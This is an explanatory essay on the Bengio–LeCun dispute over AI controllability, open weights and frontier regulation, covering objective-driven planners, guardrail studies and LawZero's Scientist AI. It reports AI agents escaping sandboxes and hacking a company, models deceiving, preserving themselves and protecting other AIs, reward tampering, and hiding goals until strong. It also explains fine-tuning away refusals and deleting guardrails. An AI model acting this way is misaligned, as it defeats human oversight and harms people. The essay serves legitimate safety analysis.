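# How LeCun's and Bengio's views of AI safety lead to opposite positions on open weights and regulation

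## What do Bengio and LeCun disagree about?

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, their field's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. They won it for their work on deep learning, the technique behind almost all current artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 Bengio and LeCun have argued in public about whether people could lose control of AI. They also take opposite sides on whether developers should let anyone download their most powerful systems, and whether the law should regulate how developers build them.

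### The two researchers

Deep learning uses networks of simple computing units arranged in many layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, and training uses examples to adjust these numbers until the network gives better answers. LeCun did foundational work on convolutional networks, which recognise images by looking for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. Bengio worked on attention, which lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most. Attention led to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. LeCun and Bengio wrote a well-known 1998 paper with two others on machines that read handwriting, and in 2015 they wrote a survey of deep learning with Hinton for the journal *Nature*.

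LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, worked with Hinton as a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto, and joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988. According to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*, he became a professor at New York University in 2003, was founding director of Facebook's AI research laboratory from 2013 to 2017, and was chief AI scientist at Facebook, now Meta, from 2018 to 2025. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, where he is executive chairman. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026).

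Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal where he is president and scientific director, with about $30 million from donors such as the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that the leading AI models were starting to deceive people and to act to preserve themselves. It is building what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The first working products are expected in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article published by Be Giant in November 2026.

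### The terms of the argument

A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next word in a text, or strictly, the next fragment of a word. Its makers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions instead of continuing a passage. ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind.

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good world model could predict, before moving its arm, that a glass on the table would fall. LeCun and Bengio both want to put such models at the centre of AI, but in different ways and for different purposes.

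An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs, visiting websites or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Agency comes in degrees. A chatbot that answers one question has little, while a program that repairs software for a day without supervision has a lot. Bengio pointed out in 2023 that people could cheaply turn a dialogue system into an agent that acts on the internet, and that a program named AutoGPT already did so.

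A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model has learned, and they are stored in files that a person can copy. Most companies with leading models keep the files to themselves and run the model on their own computers, which answer users' requests. A developer that releases open weights publishes the files, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Full open source would also include the training code and data.

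If a swindler asks a hosted model for letters that appear to come from a victim's bank, the model may refuse. If it complies, the company can still notice the requests, close the account and correct the model for all its users. A swindler who has the weights on a private computer can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance with such requests until it stops refusing. Nobody else sees the letters, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023, Bengio wrote that turning an apparently harmless system to malicious ends takes very little data and costs almost nothing. The same freedom also has good uses. For example, a hospital can fine-tune a downloaded model on patient records that never leave the building. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but only on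 the company's machines and under its rules.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Frontier regulation puts legal duties on the developers of such models, however people later use them. For example, a law requiring developers to test new models for dangerous abilities before release is frontier regulation, while a law banning discrimination by hiring software regulates a use and binds the employer.

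### What they agree on

Neither man thinks that today's language models are good enough, and neither thought so in 2023. In interviews that The Hub, a Canadian news site, recorded that June, LeCun said that language models lacked essential components of human-level intelligence and could not reason or plan. He also called them "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, and language models are still at the core of the leading systems. Bengio told the same interviewer that models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, worked like intuition because they gave an answer, usually a decent one, without thinking it through. He did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself.

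Their complaints have since diverged. LeCun's is much the same. When he left Meta, he said his company would build systems that "understand the physical world" and have lasting memory, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. Bengio now worries more about what the models have begun to do than about what they cannot do, as LawZero's founding statement shows.

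Both also expect machines to become more intelligent than people. Bengio reasons that the brain is a machine, so engineers will almost surely match it eventually, and that computers will then have the advantage because they can share what they learn far faster than people can. Speaking to The Hub, LeCun talked about "when", not if, engineers build systems with the potential for superhuman intelligence. He insisted that this would not happen overnight and that engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than a person, test them in isolation and improve them step by step.

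Both accept some regulation, although LeCun accepts less. In 2019 he described the problem of giving companies and other powerful entities good objectives as one of "law, economics, policies, ethics", and he compared future mistakes in AI to the time before cars had seat belts and roads had speed limits. In that comparison, rules come after a technology is in use and its faults are known. Bengio told The Hub that regulation was "a huge part" of making bad outcomes less likely, and that governments needed to move quickly.

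### How the disagreement became public

The disagreement began mildly in September 2019, when LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not have it. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the long argument that followed is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

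The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that a machine needs no such urge to be dangerous. If a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and it can disable a person who might switch it off, then the plan that earns the most reward includes disabling that person, because a robot that is off can't fetch coffee. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal makes certain sub-goals useful, such as staying switched on. LeCun replied that the example assumed engineers clever enough to build a superintelligent machine yet "unbelievably stupid" enough to leave safeguards out of its objective. He compared Russell's argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people.

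Bengio, acting as a kind of moderator, thought the question was whether people could close the gap between what they want and the objective they give a machine. He thought it reasonable to hope so but was not sure. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. He also worried about what would stop one greedy or foolish person from releasing a dangerous system, even if safe designs exist. Still, he agreed with LeCun that all this was a long way from a Terminator scenario.

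ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Bengio's mind. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, apparently just because it had more computing power and more or better training. He had believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he now estimated with 90% confidence that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In spring 2023 he signed two public statements that LeCun did not. The first was an open letter that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second, which he and Hinton signed in May, was a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

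The two men debated each other in Toronto on June 22, 2023, as part of the Munk Debates, a public series. The motion was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who had helped lead the call for a pause. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

LeCun's main claim, which he made to The Hub before the debate, was that safe AI is "just another engineering problem", like the safety of turbojets. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, because nobody had built one yet. He said that people will have to build human-level AI deliberately, that they will design it to be subservient, and that they will not build it if they find they cannot make it safe. He also said that criminals and terrorists will be outnumbered by better-funded people with more powerful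 AI.

Bengio's main claim was that once many people can easily get very capable AI, someone will almost certainly give it catastrophic instructions, out of malice or misunderstanding. He also worried that people could lose control of AI. He had come to accept Russell's argument that self-preservation is a useful sub-goal for almost any goal, and that it gives a machine a reason to control or deceive the people around it. He did not claim to know when such machines would arrive, but said that thirty years would worry him as much as three, because societies take decades to respond to a threat, as they have with climate change.

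LeCun was talking about what competent engineers would choose to build, and Bengio mostly about what the least careful or most hostile person would do with the result. A reader could therefore accept all of LeCun's optimism about engineers and still share Bengio's first worry. LeCun's answer to that worry was that defenders would have stronger AI, but this is a claim about the balance of power between attackers and defenders and has little to do with his turbojet argument. Bengio had once held a version of LeCun's 1930 argument himself. He recalls in his essay that before 2023 he thought it hard to design safety mechanisms for systems that nobody knew how to build, but the speed at which the systems were arriving shook that belief.

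Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, which Bengio defended, and 33% opposed it, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won with a three-point swing against the motion. The series awards victory to the side that gains the most support, so they could win even though nearly two thirds of those who voted still saw an existential threat. The three-point swing means little, especially as the voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening and people had to email their second vote.

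Bengio and LeCun still disagree after three years of new evidence. In 2026 several AI agents broke out of their developers' closed test environments, or sandboxes, and in July agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, as Ana Maria Constantin reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes and careless oversight. He therefore sees an escape as a preventable engineering failure. Bengio, by contrast, argued in 2023 that an agent can do harm precisely because it is pursuing the goal that someone gave it.

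### The two policy positions

LeCun wants developers to publish model weights, and he opposes laws that regulate the research and development of frontier models rather than their use. At the Munk Debate he said that future AI should resemble Wikipedia, open to inspection and built from contributions from millions of people. Bengio starts from precaution, and he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that even a 1% chance of a disaster was unacceptable to him. He wants governments to place duties on frontier developers before any harm occurs, hold them liable for harm their models cause, and limit the release of weights when a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

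## Why does LeCun expect AI to be controllable?

The AI that LeCun expects to be controllable is a kind that engineers have not yet built at scale. In a World Economic Forum discussion, while he was still at Meta, he called current AI "not very controllable" and predicted that a new kind would emerge within three to five years. He had described a design for this new kind in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and he now calls it objective-driven AI. Such a system would choose its actions by searching for those that best meet a stated objective within stated limits.

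### How the system would choose an action

LeCun divides the system into six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* summarises. The perception module turns camera images or other input into a compact description of the current state of the world. The world model predicts how that state will change if the system takes a given action. The cost module scores the predicted states, where lower is better. The actor, or planner, tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one with the lowest score. The other two modules, which matter less here, are a short-term memory and a configurator that adjusts the rest to the current task.

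LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, splits the cost into two parts. The task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The guardrail objectives are fixed terms that penalise danger, and they apply to every predicted state on the way, so a plan cannot pass through a dangerous state to reach a good one. (Bengio uses "guardrail" for something else, a separate predictor that blocks an AI agent's actions.)

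In words, the system chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted task cost, among those for which every predicted state satisfies every guardrail. In symbols:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} C(\hat{s}_1,\dots,\hat{s}_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\hat{s}_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } j \text{ and } t$$

Here $a_0$ to $a_{T-1}$ are the actions, $C$ is the task cost, and each $g_j$ is a guardrail, which is negative when a state violates it. The state $\hat{s}_t$ is the world model's prediction for step $t$, which may differ from the actual state.

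Control engineers have used this method for decades under the name model predictive control, usually with hand-written equations for the machine's motion. LeCun wants the system to learn its world model instead, mostly from video, and has proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for this. Nobody can predict every pixel of a video, so a JEPA learns an abstract description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and predicts the next description instead of the next image. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare this with the physics of gases, where a simple law predicts pressure from temperature and volume without using the positions of individual molecules.

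### Three plans for a hospital robot

Suppose a robot must carry medicine across a hospital, and the task cost is the number of minutes the trip takes. Plan A goes through a crowded waiting room and takes 2 minutes. Plan B uses a service corridor and takes 5. Plan C goes around the outside of the building and takes 9. One guardrail requires the robot to stay at least a metre from every person. The world model predicts that the robot will pass 30 centimetres from a patient on plan A, and will never come within two metres of anyone on the other two. The guardrail rules out plan A, so the robot takes plan B, which has a lower task cost than plan C.

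Now suppose the world model mistakes the patient's outstretched legs for part of a chair and wrongly predicts a gap of 1.4 metres. Plan A passes the check, so the robot chooses it and hits the patient, even though the planner worked correctly given that prediction.

Finally, suppose the world model is right, but someone with the weights and code has deleted the guardrail. The robot again takes plan A, because nothing in its objective counts against that plan. A more accurate world model would not help, since it would only make the system better at pursuing whatever objective remains.

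The example treats the guardrail as an absolute limit, as LeCun does when he speaks of it. His slides, however, show guardrails as costs to minimise along with the task cost, which can change which plan the system chooses. If coming too close to a person adds a penalty of 2, plan A's total cost is 4, still lower than plan B's. The system would choose plan B only if the penalty were above 3, and engineers would have to set the penalty before they knew how much time the forbidden shortcuts would save. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to safety penalties in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward: the optimisation may accept violations in return for gains elsewhere. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger if guardrails are absolute limits.

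### Why he calls this safe by construction

In July 2025 LeCun told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that such a system "can do nothing else" but accomplish its objective subject to the guardrails, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). This is plainly true in a narrow sense, because a planner that considers only plans that satisfy the guardrails cannot return one that its world model predicts will break them. Rewording a request cannot change that, whereas people have talked language models out of their refusals many times.

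LeCun thinks that a language model has no equivalent. Its objective comes from the prompt, which he called "a very weak specification", because the response depends entirely on how the model was trained to react to such prompts. Developers fine-tune the model on good answers, but as he told James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, there are infinitely many possible questions, so fine-tuning always leaves a long tail of them uncovered. This is a good argument, because a developer who has trained a model to refuse a thousand dangerous requests has evidence, but no guarantee, that it will refuse the next one.

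He also makes a weaker argument from arithmetic. If each token, or fragment of text, has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 500 tokens, that is less than 1%. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and no later token can repair an earlier one, and current models often correct mistakes in their own working. LeCun accepts that some systems now generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He calls this a primitive form of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models. The second network only rates the answers, so it does not give the guarantee he wants.

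LeCun again uses his comparison with aircraft to explain how a sound design would become a safe product. He told Thompson that an AI system would be about as likely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner is to blow up, because engineers would refine the design for decades, as they have with jet engines. Thompson replied that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs testing and government approval, but that chatbots do not because their risk is tiny.

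LeCun's estimate is a forecast, because the figure for jetliners comes from a record of millions of flights and objective-driven AI has no such record. The comparison also leaves out that a planner, unlike an aircraft, searches through thousands of possible actions for the one that scores best under an imperfect model of the world. The planner therefore tends to find the places where the model or the rules are wrong.

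### Can engineers write the constraints completely?

Distance from a person is a convenient guardrail because a sensor can measure it. "Do not harm patients" is much harder to write as a rule. The robot could also deliver the wrong drug or park in front of a fire door, and each needs its own rule. The planner will choose a plan that the rules fail to exclude if that plan scores better on its objective. Such a plan might involve resisting a person who tries to switch the system off, a possibility that Bengio takes far more seriously than LeCun does.

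LeCun has said that his architecture leads to AI that is controllable and even kind. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an online essay, grants that it might, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost, the part of the cost module that engineers fix in advance and the system cannot change. The essay's main objection is that this problem is unsolved, and most of LeCun's 2022 paper is about making the system more capable.

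A JEPA makes danger harder to detect because the guardrail has to recognise it in an abstract description of the world, and nothing in the training requires the network to keep the details that matter for safety. In *JEPA-Shield*, a study of parking by robot vehicles, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) had to train two extra networks to recover the vehicle's position and the obstacles from such a description. If the world model also keeps learning after release, its descriptions may change while the fixed guardrail still interprets them in the old way.

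LeCun told Thompson that designing objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though not an infeasible one. In his Harvard slides he adds that people have long experience of designing objectives for human and superhuman entities: "It's called law making." But laws have many gaps. Companies find them, and courts and legislatures then close some. This works tolerably well because the state can usually still correct a company after the damage has begun. The comparison therefore supports AI that people can correct, which is a weaker property than safety by construction.

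His other reply, as in 2023, is that developers would refine AI gradually. He told Thompson that they would start with systems at about the level of a rat or a cat. This should catch any fault that a weak system already shows, but it is less likely to catch gaps that only a stronger planner can find.

### Is the world model accurate where the planner pushes it?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that it often is not. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners on three published world models. In one task, the planner had to steer through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and sampled the next round around those. Its best plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost had kept falling.

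A plan can score well because it works or because the model wrongly predicts that it will. A longer search finds more of these errors, so it can end with a worse plan than it had earlier. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tried, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

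*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulated maze. Ten steps of optimisation reduced the real error from 25.3 to 23.0. After eighty more it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The model's ranking of plans had a correlation of 0.41 with the real results for action sequences from its training data, but about zero for the extreme plans that its own planner produced in a long search.

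Both studies measured whether the system reached its goal, not whether it broke a guardrail. But a guardrail in LeCun's sense relies on the same predictions. If many forbidden shortcuts score well on the task, the search will favour the few that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe, as with the patient's legs. Planning further ahead makes this worse. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives a bound on the planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

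In 2024, LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. He proposes that a system should also predict how reliable its predictions are, which he notes would let it plan for the worst case instead of the average one. Simple versions of this do not work well. Tian and colleagues tried several scores that used only the model's predictions to tell failed plans from successful ones, and the best reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a guess and 1 is perfect. They did better by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead corrects the world model after each action, using what actually happened, which helps with the next action but cannot undo any harm the first one caused.

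### What AMI Labs and others have demonstrated

AMI Labs has made little of its work public. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. AMI Labs and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

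The published research on JEPA is more informative. *GURU* (2026) recounts that by 2025 a JEPA trained on video had planned movements for real robots without extra training for the task. Kim and colleagues tested LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun helped to develop, on simulated vehicles. It reached goals about a metre away in at least 97% of trials, but goals four metres away in at most 21%. Progress is fast, however. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a new JEPA raised success on tasks involving a lot of physical contact from 28.6% to 89.7%, and on long tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. These robots push objects or find their way through rooms, and are still far from the human-level assistants LeCun has in mind.

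AMI Labs appears to have published no test of whether such a system obeys its guardrails. Kim and colleagues, from two American universities and Toyota, have done one. Their planner had to park a car or a lorry with a trailer in simulation, without hitting anything, leaving the permitted area or folding the trailer against the cab. One version resembled the design in LeCun's slides. A network predicted the clearance from obstacles along each plan, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan predicted to cause a collision. This version broke the rules in 87 of 288 trials (36.5% of those with the car, 41.7% with the lorry, and 12.5% with the car in a photorealistic setting). Kim and colleagues blame prediction errors, and add that a finite penalty cannot guarantee that the planner obeys the rules.

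Their full system broke no rule in the same 288 trials and parked successfully in 82% to 99% of them. It first measured how far a real path might stray from a predicted one by comparing the world model's predictions with 1,000 recorded drives that the model had not trained on. It then accepted a manoeuvre only if the vehicle would stay safe anywhere within that margin and could still stop safely afterwards.

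This is the best evidence so far that LeCun's approach can work, but it took more than a term in the objective. The added shield inspects each plan and rejects the unsafe ones, so it is closer in form to Bengio's guardrail, though it depends on the same world model as the planner. Zero failures in 288 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, which would be far too high for aviation. The mathematical guarantee is for 95%, and it assumes that the plan the search selects is typical of the recorded drives, an assumption that Tian and colleagues give reason to doubt. All the rules were also geometric, so they don't cover harms like deception or manipulation, which can't be measured as distances.

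*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a looser version of the idea on agents built from language models. Before each action, a language model predicted the consequences, and a gate blocked the action if they looked unsafe. With this check, all four agents followed the rules more closely in digital office work. In simulated household tasks, one agent completed a larger share of tasks safely, but the other three completed a smaller share. The check also used three to six times as much text. These agents had no JEPA and no search of the kind LeCun proposes, so he could fairly say this was not his design. Still, the study is a warning that a system can predict consequences without becoming safer.

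### Who sets the guardrails?

LeCun describes his guardrails as immutable, meaning that the AI system cannot change them, though a person with the system's files can. In his Harvard slides, he expects the leading AI platforms to be open source. Linguistic, cultural and interest groups would fine-tune them to their own needs, and everyone would share guardrails "for safety". He does not say who would write these guardrails or what would make anyone keep them.

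The objective-driven design may even make guardrails easier to remove. In a language model, the tendency to refuse is spread over billions of parameters, and a person has to fine-tune the model to weaken it. In an objective-driven system, the guardrail is a separate part. That is an advantage for inspectors, who could find and check it, but someone with bad intentions could find it just as easily and delete it.

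Safety by construction protects people only from copies whose owners have left the guardrails in place. Against the other copies, LeCun expects, as he did in 2023, that defenders will have the stronger AI, which the slides call the "Good Guys' AI police".

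## Why does Bengio see agency as the danger?

LeCun's planner pursues an objective, so it is an agent by design. Bengio thinks any such system becomes dangerous once it is capable enough, because nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this case at length and proposes powerful AI without goals as the alternative.

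Bengio and his co-authors do not object to intelligence itself. They argue that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio wants AI to be intelligent without having goals.

### How training can produce goals that nobody chose

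Developers usually train a leading model in two stages. They first train it to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to train it to produce results that people, or a program standing in for them, rate highly. Bengio thinks both stages can give the model goals its developers didn't intend.

An AI's reward may leave out something its developers care about. If they reward it for reducing deadly diseases, it could get the highest score by killing every living thing, since nothing would then be ill. Bengio and colleagues think the problem is general, even though no sensible developer would use that particular reward, because a complete specification would have to list every unacceptable act. LeCun compares objectives to laws and finds the comparison reassuring, but Bengio and colleagues take legal tax avoidance as evidence that laws leave loopholes.

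An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game only when it collected a coin, which lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. During training, both goals had led to the same behaviour, so nobody could have told by watching the agent which one it had learned.

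An agent might also seize control of its reward. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish, but a full-grown bear can take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that controls the memory can set the number as high as it likes as long as nobody interferes, which gives it a reason to prevent interference. Michael Cohen, one of the paper's authors, showed with two colleagues in 2022 that, under fairly mild assumptions, this policy earns the most reward in the long run.

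That result describes the best possible policy, but training finds policies that are merely good. An agent that has never tampered with its reward in training may never start. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system with enough knowledge of computing could work out for itself that tampering is possible. In 2025 they could cite only weak forms of tampering, in scenarios that researchers had engineered.

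A model trained only to imitate human writing, without any reward, may still pick up human drives, because people write a great deal about staying alive, getting their way and protecting their friends. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, see this as one source of implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the possible example of some models that have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. This does nothing for the user's goal, so imitation of human loyalty is a plausible explanation, although not the only one. Training a model to please its users adds a further pressure, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* blames this training for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

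### Why greater capability would make this worse

An unintended goal in a weak system is only a nuisance, so Bengio's fear also depends on Russell's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. Money, computing power, information and influence over people are useful for almost any goal too. If the system is weaker than the people around it, its best plan may be to hide its aims and behave well until it is strong enough to act on them.

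More capability raises both the chance of such an outcome and the damage it would do. An agent needs skills such as hacking and deception to escape control, and the same skills let it do more harm afterwards. A stronger planner is also better at exploiting any ambiguity in its instructions. In the world-model studies described earlier, longer searches found plans that exploited the model's errors, which is a small version of the same problem.

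LeCun answers that well-meaning people will have stronger AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that defence can be slower than attack even when the defenders are equally clever. If a hostile AI released a new virus, friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months. This is a good reply for biology, but it does not show that attackers have the advantage everywhere. In software, for instance, a defender can sometimes repair a fault within hours.

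The paper says that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to determine and argues for caution because the harm could be extreme. Its case is strongest on why a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would be hard to correct, and weaker on how often training will produce such an agent.

### Scientist AI as a predictor and a guardrail

The central component of Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a question and returns a probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as a hypothesis or a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over them.

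The training data separate what someone said from what is true. An engineer's report that a bridge is safe enters the data as "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe". "The bridge is safe" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence, allowing for the possibility that the engineer was careless or dishonest. Scientist AI is meant to learn why the engineer wrote the report, rather than learn to imitate it as an ordinary language model does.

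In mathematical terms, the Predictor approximates a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once the evidence has updated an initial estimate. If $h$ stands for a possible explanation, $x$ for the situation and $y$ for the outcome in question, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid h, x)\,P(h \mid x)$$

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital proposes to install a software patch that might make the patient monitors fail. The Predictor has two possible explanations of how the patch works. The first, with probability 0.99, is that the patch is compatible with the monitors and cannot make them fail. The second, with probability 0.01, is that it conflicts with them and makes them fail 30% of the time. The estimated probability of this harm is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. If the hospital has set a limit of 0.001, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that used only the most likely explanation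 would have estimated the risk as zero.

The agent could then propose testing the patch on a spare monitor. If the test goes well and the probability of a conflict falls to 0.002, the estimated risk falls to 0.0006 and the guardrail (in Bengio's sense, not LeCun's) allows the patch.

The example leaves out two difficulties. First, doing nothing can also be dangerous, since a hospital with unpatched software is easier to attack. The 2026 version of the design therefore compares the probability of harm from acting with the probability of harm from holding back. Second, risk accumulates over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent risk of 0.001, just within the limit, the chance of at least one harm is about 63%. A guardrail for a busy agent therefore needs a much lower limit, or it has to judge whole sequences of actions.

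Words are harder to handle than arithmetic because a word like "harm" can mean several things. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail block an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rule. This cautious approach would presumably also block many useful actions.

### How the same predictor becomes an agent

Suppose someone wants to cut the hospital's electricity bill and connects the Predictor to a short program. The program lists the actions it could take and asks, for each one, how likely the bill is to fall below a target if it takes that action. It carries out the action with the highest probability, adds the result to its next question and starts again. At each step $t$ it chooses

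$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; Q(\text{bill below target} \mid \text{history}_t, a)$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor still only answers questions, but the system as a whole now has a goal, a way to act and a supply of feedback. It may well switch off the patient monitors, because nothing in the question mentions patients.

This loop closely resembles LeCun's planner, with the Predictor in place of his world model. Both men would separate the part of a system that models the world from the part that chooses actions. LeCun expects engineers to write objectives good enough to make the combined system safe. Bengio would keep the part that chooses actions in simple code that people can audit, and use the Predictor to check what it does.

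Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an unguarded agent in this way, and they say that preventing it will take security measures and law as well as technical guardrails. So a non-agentic design doesn't remove the need to control who has the system. If the design works, it removes one danger, that of the system acquiring its own goals before anyone connects it to anything.

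### What LawZero has proved

The formal safety case, dated July 14, 2026, addresses one question, how likely training is to produce a Predictor that would cause serious harm even with the guardrail in place. The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous Predictor would be one that keeps underestimating harm in a way that lets a harmful plan go ahead.

The central theorem puts a ceiling on that probability:

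$$\Pr(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, Bengio and colleagues imagine choosing a Predictor's initial settings at random. They group the possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far each is from the honest answers. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If $C$ were a billion, the theorem would only show that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

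The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger at 20 separate checks, and each error has a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is $10^{-20}$. But errors are often related. A Predictor that is wrong about one kind of chemical might underestimate the danger every time that chemical comes up.

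The case for a small $C$ rests on a training rule called consequence-invariance. Training may reward a Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The Predictor can still predict the results of an action, including the results of publishing its own forecast. The rule is strict for a commercial product. A company that released five versions and kept the one whose customers were happiest would break it, because it would be selecting a model for its effects on people.

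The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the initial probabilities. Given these assumptions, the theorem is simple algebra, as the paper more or less says, and the safety case depends almost entirely on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper argues that they are but does not measure them in a working system. It also states what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but does not give a complete algorithm.

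Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, questions designed to trick the system, several Predictors working together, or the safety of an agent that someone builds around a Predictor. Nor does it show that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger. The network may also hold knowledge that it cannot express in words, which its explanations would omit. LawZero fairly describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. The next step is to build the system, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero C$300 million, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports.

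### The case against, as LeCun made it in 2019

Zador and LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. In their view, people fear intelligent machines because intelligence and the urge to dominate occur together in humans, who are violent, social primates. They thought the real dangers were people using AI as a weapon and the disruption of jobs.

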